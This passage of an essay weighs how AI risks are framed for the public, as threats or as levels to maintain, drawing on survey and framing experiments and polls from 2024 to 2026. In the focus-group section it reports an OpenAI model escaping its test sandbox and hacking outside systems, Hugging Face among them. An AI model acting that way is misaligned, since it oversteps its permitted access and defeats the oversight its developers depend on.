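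Rockström and three colleagues replied to another critic, Simon Lewis, in a letter to *Nature*, writing that it is a mistake to see the boundaries as a call to negotiate "static limits" (Stockholm Resilience Centre, *Reply in Nature*, 2012). The political scientist Biermann, who reviewed the literature with Rakhyun Kim, notes that researchers have reformulated the framework several times, partly because of its critics. This flexibility is good science, but it makes it easier for governments to argue with a limit, which weakens one of the attractions of having one.

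The planetary boundaries framework has attracted attention, but it is harder to say whether it has led to action. Seven of the nine processes it covers are in worse condition than ever, although they might have been worse still without the framework. The ozone layer is one of the two that have improved over the past decade, but the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals dates from 1987, long before anyone proposed planetary boundaries. The public knew that problem as the "ozone hole", which is closer to a threat description.

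Levels for AI would have less historical evidence behind them than levels for the climate. Laboratories have measured carbon dioxide in the same units for decades, and scientists can use the Holocene, a long period in which human societies did well, as a baseline. Trust and oversight have no comparable record. People made all decisions before AI systems made any, so a historical baseline for human control would be 100%, and every use of AI would count as a decline. Someone would have to choose a lower figure without historical evidence.

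### Aiming higher than today

A government that promises to maintain a level succeeds if nothing gets worse. *A Roadmap for Governing AI* (Allen, Hubbard and colleagues, 2024) calls for a more ambitious goal, arguing that governments should do more than react to harms, punish offenders and defend the status quo, and should start by asking how technology can advance human flourishing.

Allen and her co-authors argue that people cannot flourish without autonomy, which includes protection from interference and a share in governing their communities. Autonomy in turn requires democracy and enough economic power to take part in it. Rules on privacy, accountability and transparency help to protect individuals, but give a society little guidance on which goals to pursue. Allen and her co-authors therefore want large public investments in public goods, skilled staff and democracy.

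This supports the half of the case for levels that is about naming a good condition and working towards it. But it counts against the word "maintain", because if many people already have little say in how AI affects their work, keeping their influence at today's level preserves an unsatisfactory situation.

The choice of goal also affects the budget, even without any status-quo bias that the word "maintain" may trigger. If people can reverse 92% of important AI decisions and the floor is 90%, there is no shortfall, and a finance ministry could reasonably ask why oversight needs more money. A goal of 99% leaves a seven-point shortfall, which is a reason to spend more this year. To justify more spending, an advocate of the 90% floor would have to forecast a decline, which would make the description partly a threat.

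Allen and colleagues see some role for maintenance. One of their six tasks for government is to "maintain human mastery" over capabilities that may emerge in AI systems. Others include steering technology towards public goods, building people's skills and strengthening democracy. This division is sensible because maintenance suits a condition that is good now and would be hard to recover, and control over advanced AI may be one. Maintenance suits economic power or democratic participation less well because they have much room to improve. The AI Transition Model could accommodate both maintenance and improvement, since it encourages researchers to look for gaps between current and "optimal" levels.

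Their argument is about what governments should want. It includes no experiment on whether the public would pay more for flourishing than for safety.

### False precision

The problem with the human agency table is false precision, since its figures look like knowledge but may be guesses. A threat description can have the same problem, as when it gives a 10% chance of extinction. But it can leave out the number and still work as a warning, whereas a level without a number, such as "keep trust high", is hardly a standard because it commits a government to very little.

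One remedy is to say openly that the threshold is a guess. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* simulates how much work cooperative and uncooperative AI systems could do over time. The modellers treat 10% uncooperative labour as the start of high risk, but say that they chose the figure "somewhat arbitrarily" and that its exact value means little, so a reader can see that 9% and 11% are not importantly different. They also run the model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs and show the range that contains 85% of the results.

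That caution may be lost in policy, because a law needs a definite threshold and companies may aim to only just meet it.

An arbitrary line can still be useful. Driving does not suddenly become dangerous at 51 kilometres per hour, but a limit of 50 works well enough because police can measure speed and going faster is reliably more dangerous. Carbon dioxide levels meet the same two conditions. The share of self-directed content meets neither yet, since there is no agreed measure and more is not always better. For example, someone who lets a recommendation system choose their music may lose nothing they care about. The share of AI decisions that people can reverse falls in between. Auditors could check a sample of decisions, and more reversibility is usually better, although it takes time and money. So false precision is a strong objection to some AI levels but not to the format as a whole.

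### Whether numbers calm people

Even an accurate number might weaken the case for action if it makes a danger feel smaller. The closest evidence, from China, is *Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which reports seven online experiments with 1,907 participants in total.

In the first study, 322 people read a fictional forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. One group then read the 58% figure again. A second read a list of industries that would lose jobs, such as logistics and manufacturing. A third read the same list with a percentage for each industry, from 7% to 10%, adding up to 58%. The third group found AI less threatening than the other two groups did and thought the job losses less likely. The first two groups did not differ significantly.

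The other six experiments compared only the two lists. The table shows average threat ratings on a seven-point scale, and the last column expresses each difference in standard deviations, calculated from the published averages and spreads.

| Experiment | Set-up | Threat, plain list | Threat, list with percentages | Gap in SDs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | Several industries | 4.86 | 4.27 | 0.44 |
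| 3 | Only two items: services (28%) and everything else (30%) | 4.71 | 4.24 | 0.39 |
| 4 | Two items, with a higher total (59%) for the group that saw percentages | 4.65 | 4.19 | 0.38 |
| 5 | Several industries, plus a test of how well people tolerate ambiguity | 4.60 | 4.21 | 0.36 |
| 6 | Several industries, plus questions on AI research policy | 4.59 | 3.95 | 0.69 |
| 7 | Several industries, plus advice to a friend looking for work | 4.39 | 3.93 | 0.44 |

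In the fourth experiment, people who read the worse forecast were less worried. Wu and colleagues think that readers average the percentages instead of adding them up, so that 29% and 30% feel like a risk of about 30%. Confusion may also have contributed. In the English translation, participants read that 28% of the replaced jobs would come from services and 30% from all other industries. Taken literally, those two figures should add up to 100%, and readers who noticed that they don't may have trusted the forecast less.

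The calming effect was not universal. In the fifth experiment it was 0.66 points among people who tolerate ambiguity well and a statistically insignificant 0.12 among those who do not. (The paper's conclusion, at least in translation, has the two groups the wrong way round.)

The breakdown also changed a policy judgment. In the sixth experiment, support for AI research and development, including public funding for it, averaged 5.25 among people who saw percentages and 4.68 among those who did not, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The researchers attributed only 0.13 points of that gap to people feeling less threatened. They did not ask about regulating AI or paying for safety work, so it is unclear whether people who saw percentages would also have wanted fewer rules.

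Splitting the total into smaller pieces lowered the sense of threat. These results do not establish that numbers calm people, because everyone read a total of 58% or 59%, including the people who stayed more worried, and no group read a forecast without a number.

The list with percentages also has only a limited resemblance to a level description. Wu and colleagues call it a "probability frame", but 58% is a predicted share of jobs, not the chance of an event. Like a level, the figure is a number that doesn't name a culprit, but it has no current value or limit, and a higher figure is worse. A level description of the same risk might be "people now do nearly all paid work, and policy should keep them doing at least 80% of it". All the participants in the experiments instead read threat descriptions with different amounts of detail.

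In an experiment that Wu and colleagues cite, Kim and Song described an AI system that completes eight out of ten tasks as having either an 80% success rate or a 20% error rate. People trusted it more when they were given the success rate. A level such as "Reviewers can reverse 92% of AI decisions" is similar in one respect. It also uses a large number that sounds good, so it could be reassuring for the same reason.

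If levels are meant to convey urgency, the Chinese results are most relevant to the design of dashboards. A dashboard that splits the loss of oversight into a dozen small percentages, one for each industry, might make the total loss feel smaller than it is. The planetary boundaries researchers avoid this by leading with a single count, that seven of nine boundaries have been crossed.

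## The case that the harm named matters more than the wording

People who favour describing risks as threats and people who favour describing them as levels both assume that wording matters a good deal. A third position is that the harm described matters more. If so, a parent will pay attention to a text about chatbots and teenage suicide whether it is a warning or a safety standard, and few people will pay attention to a text about human extinction in either form.

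Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make this case for AI in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They start from salience, which is how important people consider an issue relative to others. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions settle issues that rank this low without much regard for voters, so anyone who wants AI regulated must first make voters care about it more.

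Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that warnings of extinction are effective, for three reasons. The first is terror management theory, whose experimental support is shaky. The second is that people underestimate exponential growth, so a story in which AI improves itself faster and faster feels unrealistic. The third is that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves (the self-reference effect). Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so warnings about one may be harder to remember than warnings about harms to jobs or children, which adults can relate to their own work or childhood. The researchers concede that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of these mechanisms affects how people respond to AI risk.

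In the polls they cite, around 60% of people are concerned about the larger danger, losing control of AI. That is about the same as the shares in the Seismic survey who were concerned about AI's effect on jobs (57%) and on relationships (60%). The argument therefore has to depend on which worry would get people to act, rather than on how many people worry about each harm.

### Eighteen messages, four at a time

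To find out, Trippenbach and colleagues used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, a polling technique that makes people choose between messages instead of rating them one by one. It had four steps:

1. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.
2. On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans each answered 15 questions online. Every question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random.
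3. From each set of four, respondents picked the most compelling message and the least compelling one. The aim was to identify messages that would make people likely to act, for instance by signing a petition.
4. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote, gave each message a score, and averaged the scores by theme.

Each person saw each message about three times, and each message appeared roughly 3,500 times in all. The method has an advantage over ordinary rating scales, on which people can call every harm very important.

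Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest score. Respondents were more likely to reject than to choose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk. Existential risk ranked last overall, and its best result was fourth out of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

This ranking doesn't fit well with the idea that people avoid thinking about death. Weapons of mass destruction kill on a huge scale, and the subject of children led focus group participants to bring up real teenage suicides, yet both themes ranked above extinction. It seems more likely that respondents found extinction abstract or hard to believe.

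Trippenbach and colleagues also compared tactics, such as stating a risk, appealing to consensus and telling a story. They concluded that the theme mattered more than the tactic, although stating a risk worked best when the theme was jobs or children. This fits the danger packet experiment, in which new content changed people's opinions but human-sounding wording did not. However, none of the tactics they name resembles a level to maintain, so they did not test the contrast between threats and levels.

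With only three messages per theme, an effect of wording can also look like an effect of theme. One mental health message, in which the speaker describes an AI therapist that made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's average. Without it, mental health averaged about zero. The low score for existential risk may similarly be partly due to the three sentences chosen to represent it.

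A ranking of this kind also can't show whether any message worked. In the simplest scoring, a message gains a point when someone picks it as most compelling and loses a point when someone picks it as least compelling. Every answer adds one point and removes one, so the 18 scores sum to zero. Some messages will score above zero and others below it, whether all 18 are persuasive or all 18 are useless. Someone alarmed by every message, but slightly more by jobs than by extinction, could give the same answers as someone who found them all silly.

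The researchers could not measure an effect because they had neither a group that read nothing nor a survey of attitudes before and after. They also measured what people found compelling, which may not predict what people do. In the focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The winning theme may therefore be a poor way to get people to sign petitions.

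Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners as well as researchers. Two work for the Seismic Foundation, one for the agency Blue State and one for the Centre for Future Generations, and in their paper they openly call for mobilising the public. A low score for extinction does not obviously suit them, since they want to reduce that risk too. But they had already come to favour focusing on jobs and children after Seismic's earlier survey, so the MaxDiff test was a check on a strategy they had reason to like.

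The strategy works only if public anger about, say, chatbots and suicide produces general rules, such as safety testing before release, independent audits and legal liability, which would also help against catastrophes. Trippenbach and colleagues hope it will, but admit that it could instead produce only age limits for chatbots. An advocate who wants money for human oversight of advanced AI can't assume that a successful campaign about children will provide it.

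### Whether worry runs out

If people can only worry about so much, drawing attention to one harm takes it away from others. Critics of extinction warnings have often made this argument. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested this argument with 10,800 participants. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

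Participants in three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in style.

Participants then judged, depending on the experiment, whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the ratings of people who read the existential headlines differed from the control group's.

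| Rating | Experiment (scale) | Difference from control | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI could cause existential harms | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI could cause immediate harms | 1 (1 to 5) | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 (1 to 5) | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harms are likely | 2 (1 to 10) | +0.36 | 0.37 |
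| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact | 2 (1 to 10) | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 (1 to 10) | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05. The adjustment makes that threshold harder to meet, which is sensible because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few would look true by chance.

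Six of the seven differences for immediate harms are positive, whereas all seven should be negative if people had only a fixed amount of worry. The negative one only just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the third experiment had more participants and did not reproduce it. The one difference that clearly passes the threshold is an increase, which suggests that reading about extinction made some people slightly more worried about immediate harms too.

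*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes the result as support for a general rule that worry about one AI risk tends to increase worry about others. That slightly overstates the data, since most of the increases are too small to distinguish from chance. The safer conclusion is that warnings of extinction did not consistently reduce other concerns.

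That conclusion is about beliefs. Survey respondents can rate one risk higher without rating another lower, but newspapers have limited space and finance ministries have limited budgets. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that the discussion of long-term risks is not "automatically" at the expense of present ones. Her experiments leave open whether a legislator who funds research on catastrophic risks will spend less on fighting bias.

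The results agree with the MaxDiff ranking in one respect. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, although extinction would be far worse than biased hiring. Perhaps people rate anything serious near the top of a ten-point scale.

Extinction warnings ranked last, but the experiments also show that this is weak evidence against them. Five headlines about existential risk raised belief in that risk by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. A message can be less compelling than others and still change people's minds, and only an experiment with a control group can detect this.

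### Explaining a harm and calming a fear

In its brief on AI, the FrameWorks Institute recommends describing AI as a computer process for finding patterns in data, without awareness or consciousness. It argues that pushing "existential fears" into the background this way lets people focus on what they can control, such as bias in policing or health care. This argument assumes that people have a fixed amount of concern, but evidence from Hoes and Gilardi suggests that they can be concerned about both existential risks and immediate harms.

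In focus groups and interviews, participants who had said that AI might take over society seemed reassured to read in the definition that AI is not conscious. The institute counts this as a success because it regards the fear as a misconception. Someone who thinks loss of control is a real danger would count it as a failure, and could point out that an AI system does not have to be conscious to break into a computer network. Any advice about which harms to name therefore depends on a judgment about which harms are real.

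The FrameWorks Institute ran three waves of survey experiments with 7,867 American adults between July 2022 and March 2023 but published the results only in 2026. Respondents either read a short message, which they had to keep on screen for at least 30 seconds, or went straight to the questions.

The most useful comparison is between two messages that both described AI as an "echo". In the first, AI echoed the biases of society, and in the second, it also echoed the interests of powerful people. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 1.75% higher than in the control group with the first message and 6.50% higher with the second. The metaphor was the same, so the difference presumably came from naming who benefits, which fits the view that content matters more than wording.

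This evidence is not strong, though. The institute compared each message with the control group and not with the other messages, so the gap between the two echoes could be due to chance. It also tested 32 messages on five sets of questions with a significance threshold of 0.05, so about eight of the 160 comparisons would be expected to appear significant even if no message had any effect. Most of the answers also came before the public had much experience of chatbots, since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

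One part of the second wave came close to comparing threats with levels. A message critical of the status quo described companies putting profits above the public interest and harming people now. Another described a future in which companies are open about their data and AI improves everyone's quality of life. Respondents then said whether they supported policies such as a federal commission to regulate AI. The institute published four graphs in support of its recommendations. They do not cover these two messages, and they show beliefs about AI rather than support for policies.

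Those results would be useful, but they would not be a full test. The hopeful message described a goal to reach without giving a current value or a minimum, and it also mentioned the harm to poorer communities that regulation would have to prevent.

### Dangers that have already happened

Trippenbach and colleagues support their case with Google search data. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, despite the Center for AI Safety's statement and an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when the press covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California. Searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time.

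They read this as a difference between harm that is close to home and harm that is remote. But Raine's death had already happened and human extinction had not, so the data can't separate the effect of who was harmed from the effect of whether the harm had happened. A search may also reflect curiosity about the news more than a wish for new laws.

Focus groups held in 2026 give some idea of whether the harm named matters more than the wording. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds, one in late July and one in August, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants in a dial test turn a dial while listening to a script, so that researchers can see which passages they like.

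The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Between the rounds, details of a real incident became public. An OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where the company was testing it, and hacked outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second script replaced the executives' warnings with an account of this incident.

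According to Engagious, the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants who might have dismissed a catastrophe as science fiction now had an example of something similar, and many were horrified. Most had not heard of the incident before.

If this is right, Trippenbach and colleagues have drawn their distinction in the wrong place. The harm was still loss of control over AI, which had seemed remote but became plausible once there was a case to point to. They come close to saying so in a footnote, where they argue that *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, affected public opinion because viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War.

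The focus groups are weak evidence, though. The summary gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores. Engagious also changed several parts of the script at once. The new script acknowledged that the risks sound like Hollywood, which might have disarmed sceptics by itself. It also replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which users did not believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. News about AI may also have shifted opinion between July and August. A fair test would randomly assign people to hear about either the warnings or the incident and keep the rest of the script the same.

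The story may also have changed beliefs more than policy views. In the first round, participants already supported all six policies Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

### Indicators and focusing events

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why officials pay attention to some problems and ignore others for years. One reason he identified is that officials notice changes in indicators, which are routinely tracked figures such as the number of road deaths or the cost of a health programme. Another is that a focusing event, such as a plane crash or a bridge collapse, makes a problem hard to ignore.

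A level description is essentially an indicator with a minimum attached. A threat description resembles a focusing event, because both present a problem as something bad that happens. But a threat is a forecast, which people can doubt, as the conservatives in the first round of focus groups did. Rewriting a level as a threat may therefore achieve much less than an actual event would, because it has the drama of an event without the proof.

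Kingdon also thought that a focusing event rarely puts an issue on the policy agenda by itself. It usually has to reinforce a concern that people already have, or be followed by figures showing that it was not a freak accident. Descriptions of threats and levels could work together in the same way. After a model breaks out of a test environment, officials will want to know how often this happens. One policy in the Engagious script, which would require AI companies to report worrying incidents, would provide that figure.

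Some harms are easier to measure than others. Governments have measured unemployment for generations, so a description of the risk to jobs as a level to maintain could use a familiar figure. Extinction has no comparable figure because it can't be partly measured before it happens. An advocate would have to track a substitute, such as the share of AI decisions that people can reverse, and explain why it matters.

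People do not necessarily follow a familiar figure, though. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll that Trippenbach and colleagues cite, 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work, at a time when unemployment was about 4.2%. That seemingly healthy level had evidently not reassured them. They were probably thinking about where unemployment was heading, as a threat description would have prompted them to do.

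### AI's place on the agenda in late 2026

The incidents of 2026, in which AI models broke into outside systems, were potential focusing events. If they did focus attention, AI should have risen among the public's priorities by the autumn.

Concern about AI was widespread by 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, but that they were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reports that 64% held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which nearly three in four thought technology companies were not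 doing enough to prevent harm.

None of these figures measures salience, because a person can be concerned about AI and 20 other things. Polls that ask about priorities give very different results. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about eight in ten registered voters wanted lowering the cost of living to be among the next Congress's highest priorities, and about seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war came top in Gallup's survey before the November midterm elections. An AP-NORC survey placed the economy and living costs well ahead of AI, according to *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026).

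So the incidents did not push AI to the top of the list. They may have moved it up from a lower position, but showing that would take a poll that asked the same question before and after the summer, and no pollster appears to have published one. The closest baseline is a spring survey of senior congressional staff in Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Only 6% expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues in the midterms, while 93% named inflation. But the staff were guessing what voters thought, so comparing their answers with the autumn polls would not show a trend.

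Several things may explain why the incidents did not have a larger effect. The incidents competed with prices and a war for voters' attention. The break-ins harmed companies, and few voters could have named a victim. In August, most of the Engagious participants had not heard of them, though more people presumably had by late September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic.

Polls about priorities may also understate how much AI matters to voters. Someone who fears losing a job to AI could reasonably answer "the economy". Trippenbach and colleagues found that people tend to see AI as part of a wider set of pressures that make life less stable. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that the share of American workers who worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete rose by seven points in a year to 27%. That question covers all technology,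 and the rise probably has more to do with news about work than with hacking.

Data centres are the clearest case of strong feeling about something close to home. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that in May 2026, before the summer's incidents, seven in ten Americans opposed the construction of an AI data centre in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. A separate poll that EconoTimes reported in November put opposition at 72%. The polls may not be strictly comparable, but opposition was already high before the incidents and seems to have barely changed after them. People did not need a warning about rogue AI or a measured level of risk to oppose a data centre near their homes.

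## Does greater alarm become support for policy?

Most people who warn about AI want a law, an inspection regime or a budget, so a description that alarms readers without changing their policy judgments achieves only part of their aim. Sahn and colleagues measured both alarm and policy judgments in experiments where people read about the same condition in negative or positive words. The experiments were about American social problems, not AI, but they give the closest available evidence on how this choice of words affects readers.

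### One fact in two wordings

In January 2020 the researchers surveyed 3,510 people from a nationally representative American panel. About half took part in an experiment on how people judge problems. Each read a short factual text on access to hospitals, high school graduation, drinking water or marine debris (plastic and other rubbish in fish sold as food).

On all four issues, things were going well in about 80% of cases and badly in about 20%, and each person saw one of these figures, chosen at random. For the hospital issue, one group read that "80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital to get adequate care" in an emergency, and the other read that "20% of Americans live too far from a hospital to get adequate care". Everyone then answered four questions on seven-point scales.

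| Question | Average, negative wording | Average, positive wording | Difference | Difference in SDs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How angry does this make you? | 3.73 | 3.06 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| How serious is the problem? | 4.74 | 4.26 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| How worried are you? | 3.92 | 3.45 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| How much priority should government give it? | 4.57 | 4.29 | 0.28 | 0.16 |

All four differences are too large to attribute to chance. Each group could have worked out the other's information by subtraction, but the negative wording made people angrier, more worried and more likely to call the problem serious. It had the smallest effect on the only question about government.

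Like a level description, the positive texts give a current value in favourable words, but they set no minimum. The negative texts have the tone of a threat description but include no forecast or culprit. So the experiment provides evidence about the choice of positive or negative words, but little about the other differences between the two formats.

The results also varied by issue.

| Issue | Effect on anger | Effect on seriousness | Effect on priority | p-value for priority |
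| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospitals | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.158 |
| High school graduation | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.138 |
| Drinking water | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.762 |
| Marine debris | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.53 | below 0.001 |

The effect on priority was clear only for marine debris. The unclear results for hospitals and graduation are weak evidence against an effect, because each issue had only 420 to 460 respondents and both estimates were close to the overall 0.28. Drinking water was the exception, since the negative wording raised anger by half a point but hardly changed priority.

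Marine debris was also the issue that made people angriest in general, and anger may be part of the explanation. The researchers asked the four questions in random order. When the question about anger came first, the effect of wording on priority was 0.49 points, compared with 0.19 when it came later. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.096). If it is real, a threat description that blames AI companies might have a larger effect than these texts, which gave readers nobody in particular to be angry with.

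### Policies described as gains or losses

The other half of the sample read the same factual texts, then read about an invented bill in Congress. The hospital bill would cost $10 billion a year and combine tax incentives, regulatory reforms and public outreach. One group read that it would raise the share of Americans living close enough to a hospital from 80% to 90%, and the other read that it would cut the share living too far away from 20% to 10%. Respondents then said whether they approved of the bill, would support a petition for it and would volunteer to help.

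The wording made no detectable difference to any of the three answers on any of the four issues. The answers leaned consistently in the direction the researchers had predicted only for drinking water, by 0.11 to 0.24 points. On the other issues, the differences were 0.11 points or less and often in the opposite direction.

People who read about the bill in negative words had also read about the problem in negative words, in the same text that made people in the first experiment angrier and more worried. These readers were presumably angrier too, although nobody asked them, but they did not support the bill any more than the others did. So the experiment tested not only the wording of the policy but also whether alarm about the problem increases support for a remedy, and it found no sign that it does.

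The experiments could still have missed a small effect. In the first experiment, the estimate for priority had a standard error of about 0.08 points with all four issues combined. An experiment on a single issue, with a quarter of the respondents, would have a standard error about twice as large and could easily miss a true effect of 0.2 points. But if every issue had an effect of that size, the differences should mostly have been in the same direction.

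Earlier research, which Sahn and colleagues review, is divided. In an experiment by Ash and Schmierbach, students read either the percentages of black and white college athletes who graduated or the percentages who did not. The second group thought the racial gap was more serious, but both groups had similar opinions on remedies.

Quattrone and Tversky, however, found that wording can change a policy choice. They asked people to choose between two economic policies and gave everyone the same inflation figures. When the outcomes were described as 90% and 95% employment, 46% of people chose the policy with more jobs. When the same outcomes were described as 10% and 5% unemployment, 64% chose it.

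Perhaps this worked because people had to compare two policies, and 5% unemployment is clearly half of 10%, while 95% employment looks much like 90%. If so, describing a good AI policy by the level it maintains could make it look weak. For example, raising the share of AI decisions that people can reverse from 90% to 95% sounds like a minor improvement, though it halves the share that nobody can reverse. But the hospital bill also halved a bad figure and gained no support from it, so emphasizing the bad figure may not help when people judge only one policy.

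### Between the problem and the government

Why would wording change how people feel about a problem and not what they want done? Sahn and colleagues offer three possible answers:

- Turning from the problem to the government brings up new thoughts and feelings, which crowd out the ones that the wording produced.
- The change of subject makes people stop and think instead of reacting automatically, especially when they have just read the details of a bill.
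- People already have opinions about what government should do, and fall back on them.

There is slight evidence for the last of these. Party identification correlated more strongly with the priority people gave a problem (0.28) than with their anger, worry or sense of its seriousness (0.20 on average). Wording also changed priority more among independents (by 0.57 points) than among Republicans (by 0.26), but this difference could easily be due to chance.

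In an October 2026 University of Southern California survey of 2,980 Americans, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to act in society's interest when developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026, *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*). Someone who distrusts both could be very alarmed about AI and still expect nothing good from a federal programme. Yet 76% of the same sample said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Distrust therefore doesn't seem to stop people wanting regulation, though it may put them off a particular bill.

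Sahn and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in their design. The first is that nobody answered the questions without reading a text, so the negative wording may have raised concern, the positive wording may have lowered it, or both. This matters for AI because if reassuring figures account for most of the difference, publishing levels could lower concern about AI risks, and warnings can't be relied on to raise it.

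The other weakness is that the key words about the policy came at the end of a long text, when some readers were probably losing interest. The researchers would like to see a test with just a short statement of the policy's aim, which would better show whether wording can ever matter. The long version may be more realistic for predicting what happens in practice, because a proposal to regulate AI also comes with a cost, an agency and pages of detail.

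### New information

Brodeur and colleagues gave people different facts about AI rather than the same fact in different words. The positive message described how AI can save energy, mainly in buildings, and the negative one compared AI's energy use to that of whole countries. A control group read no message. Some participants were told that their message came from a scientist and others that it came from a journalist, but this made little difference.

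The table shows how far each message moved answers from the control group's average, on scales running from −100 to 100.

| Question | Positive message | Negative message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Will AI be good for the environment? | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Would you support stricter environmental regulation of AI companies? | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Would you support subsidies for heating and cooling systems that use AI? | +15.4 | −6.3 |

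Both messages changed beliefs about the environment roughly five times as much as they changed support for regulation. Similarly, the risk article in the May 2024 experiment changed expectations of AI nearly four times as much as it changed views on regulation.

The evidence on regulation is also weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, positive messages lowered support for regulation, but the 4.2-point drop was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.069). The 5.4-point increase after negative messages was significant (p = 0.027). Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which are easier to pass because they count only differences in the predicted direction. With the more common two-sided test, the increase after negative messages would also have just missed significance.

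Comparing the two messages with each other is more convincing, since their readers ended up nearly ten points apart. If the five groups were about equal in size, the published p-values imply that chance would very rarely produce such a gap, and that the new information in each message moved support for regulation by only about 0.1 SDs. Wording alone had a slightly larger effect on government priority across the four social problems, at 0.16 SDs.

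The exception is the positive message's effect on subsidies, which was three quarters as large as its effect on beliefs. Brodeur and colleagues point out that this message and the subsidy were both about saving energy in buildings. Readers had just learned that the technology works, a direct reason to help people buy it. Learning that AI uses a lot of electricity is a less direct reason to regulate AI companies, because readers still don't know whether the rules would reduce that use or what else they would do.

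This suggests why changing a message's content can shift policy views when rewording the same content does not. A person deciding whether to support the hospital bill needs to know whether the programme would work and whether it is worth $10 billion a year. Reading "20% too far" instead of "80% close enough" may change how they feel about the situation, but it doesn't help them answer either question, whereas a new fact might. By this reasoning, a warning about AI should gain support for a policy when it explains how the harm comes about and how the policy would prevent it. The same explanation should work just as well when the risk is described as a level to maintain.

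That conclusion is an inference from two quite different studies, one on familiar social problems in 2020 and the other on AI in 2025. The positive AI message was about technology in buildings and the negative one was about AI in general, so comparing them cannot show how much of the effect came from the facts and how much from the tone.

### An alarming speech

Politicians usually deliver facts, tone and promises together. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, tested packages of this kind on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. Participants read one of three statements by an invented politician about automation and AI, or no statement:

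- The pessimistic statement predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers.
- The optimistic statement predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology.
- The balanced statement called the future uncertain, and promised to do both.

The researchers then asked participants whether politicians should intervene and offered them three Change.org petitions, one matching each statement. The table shows differences from the control group in percentage points.

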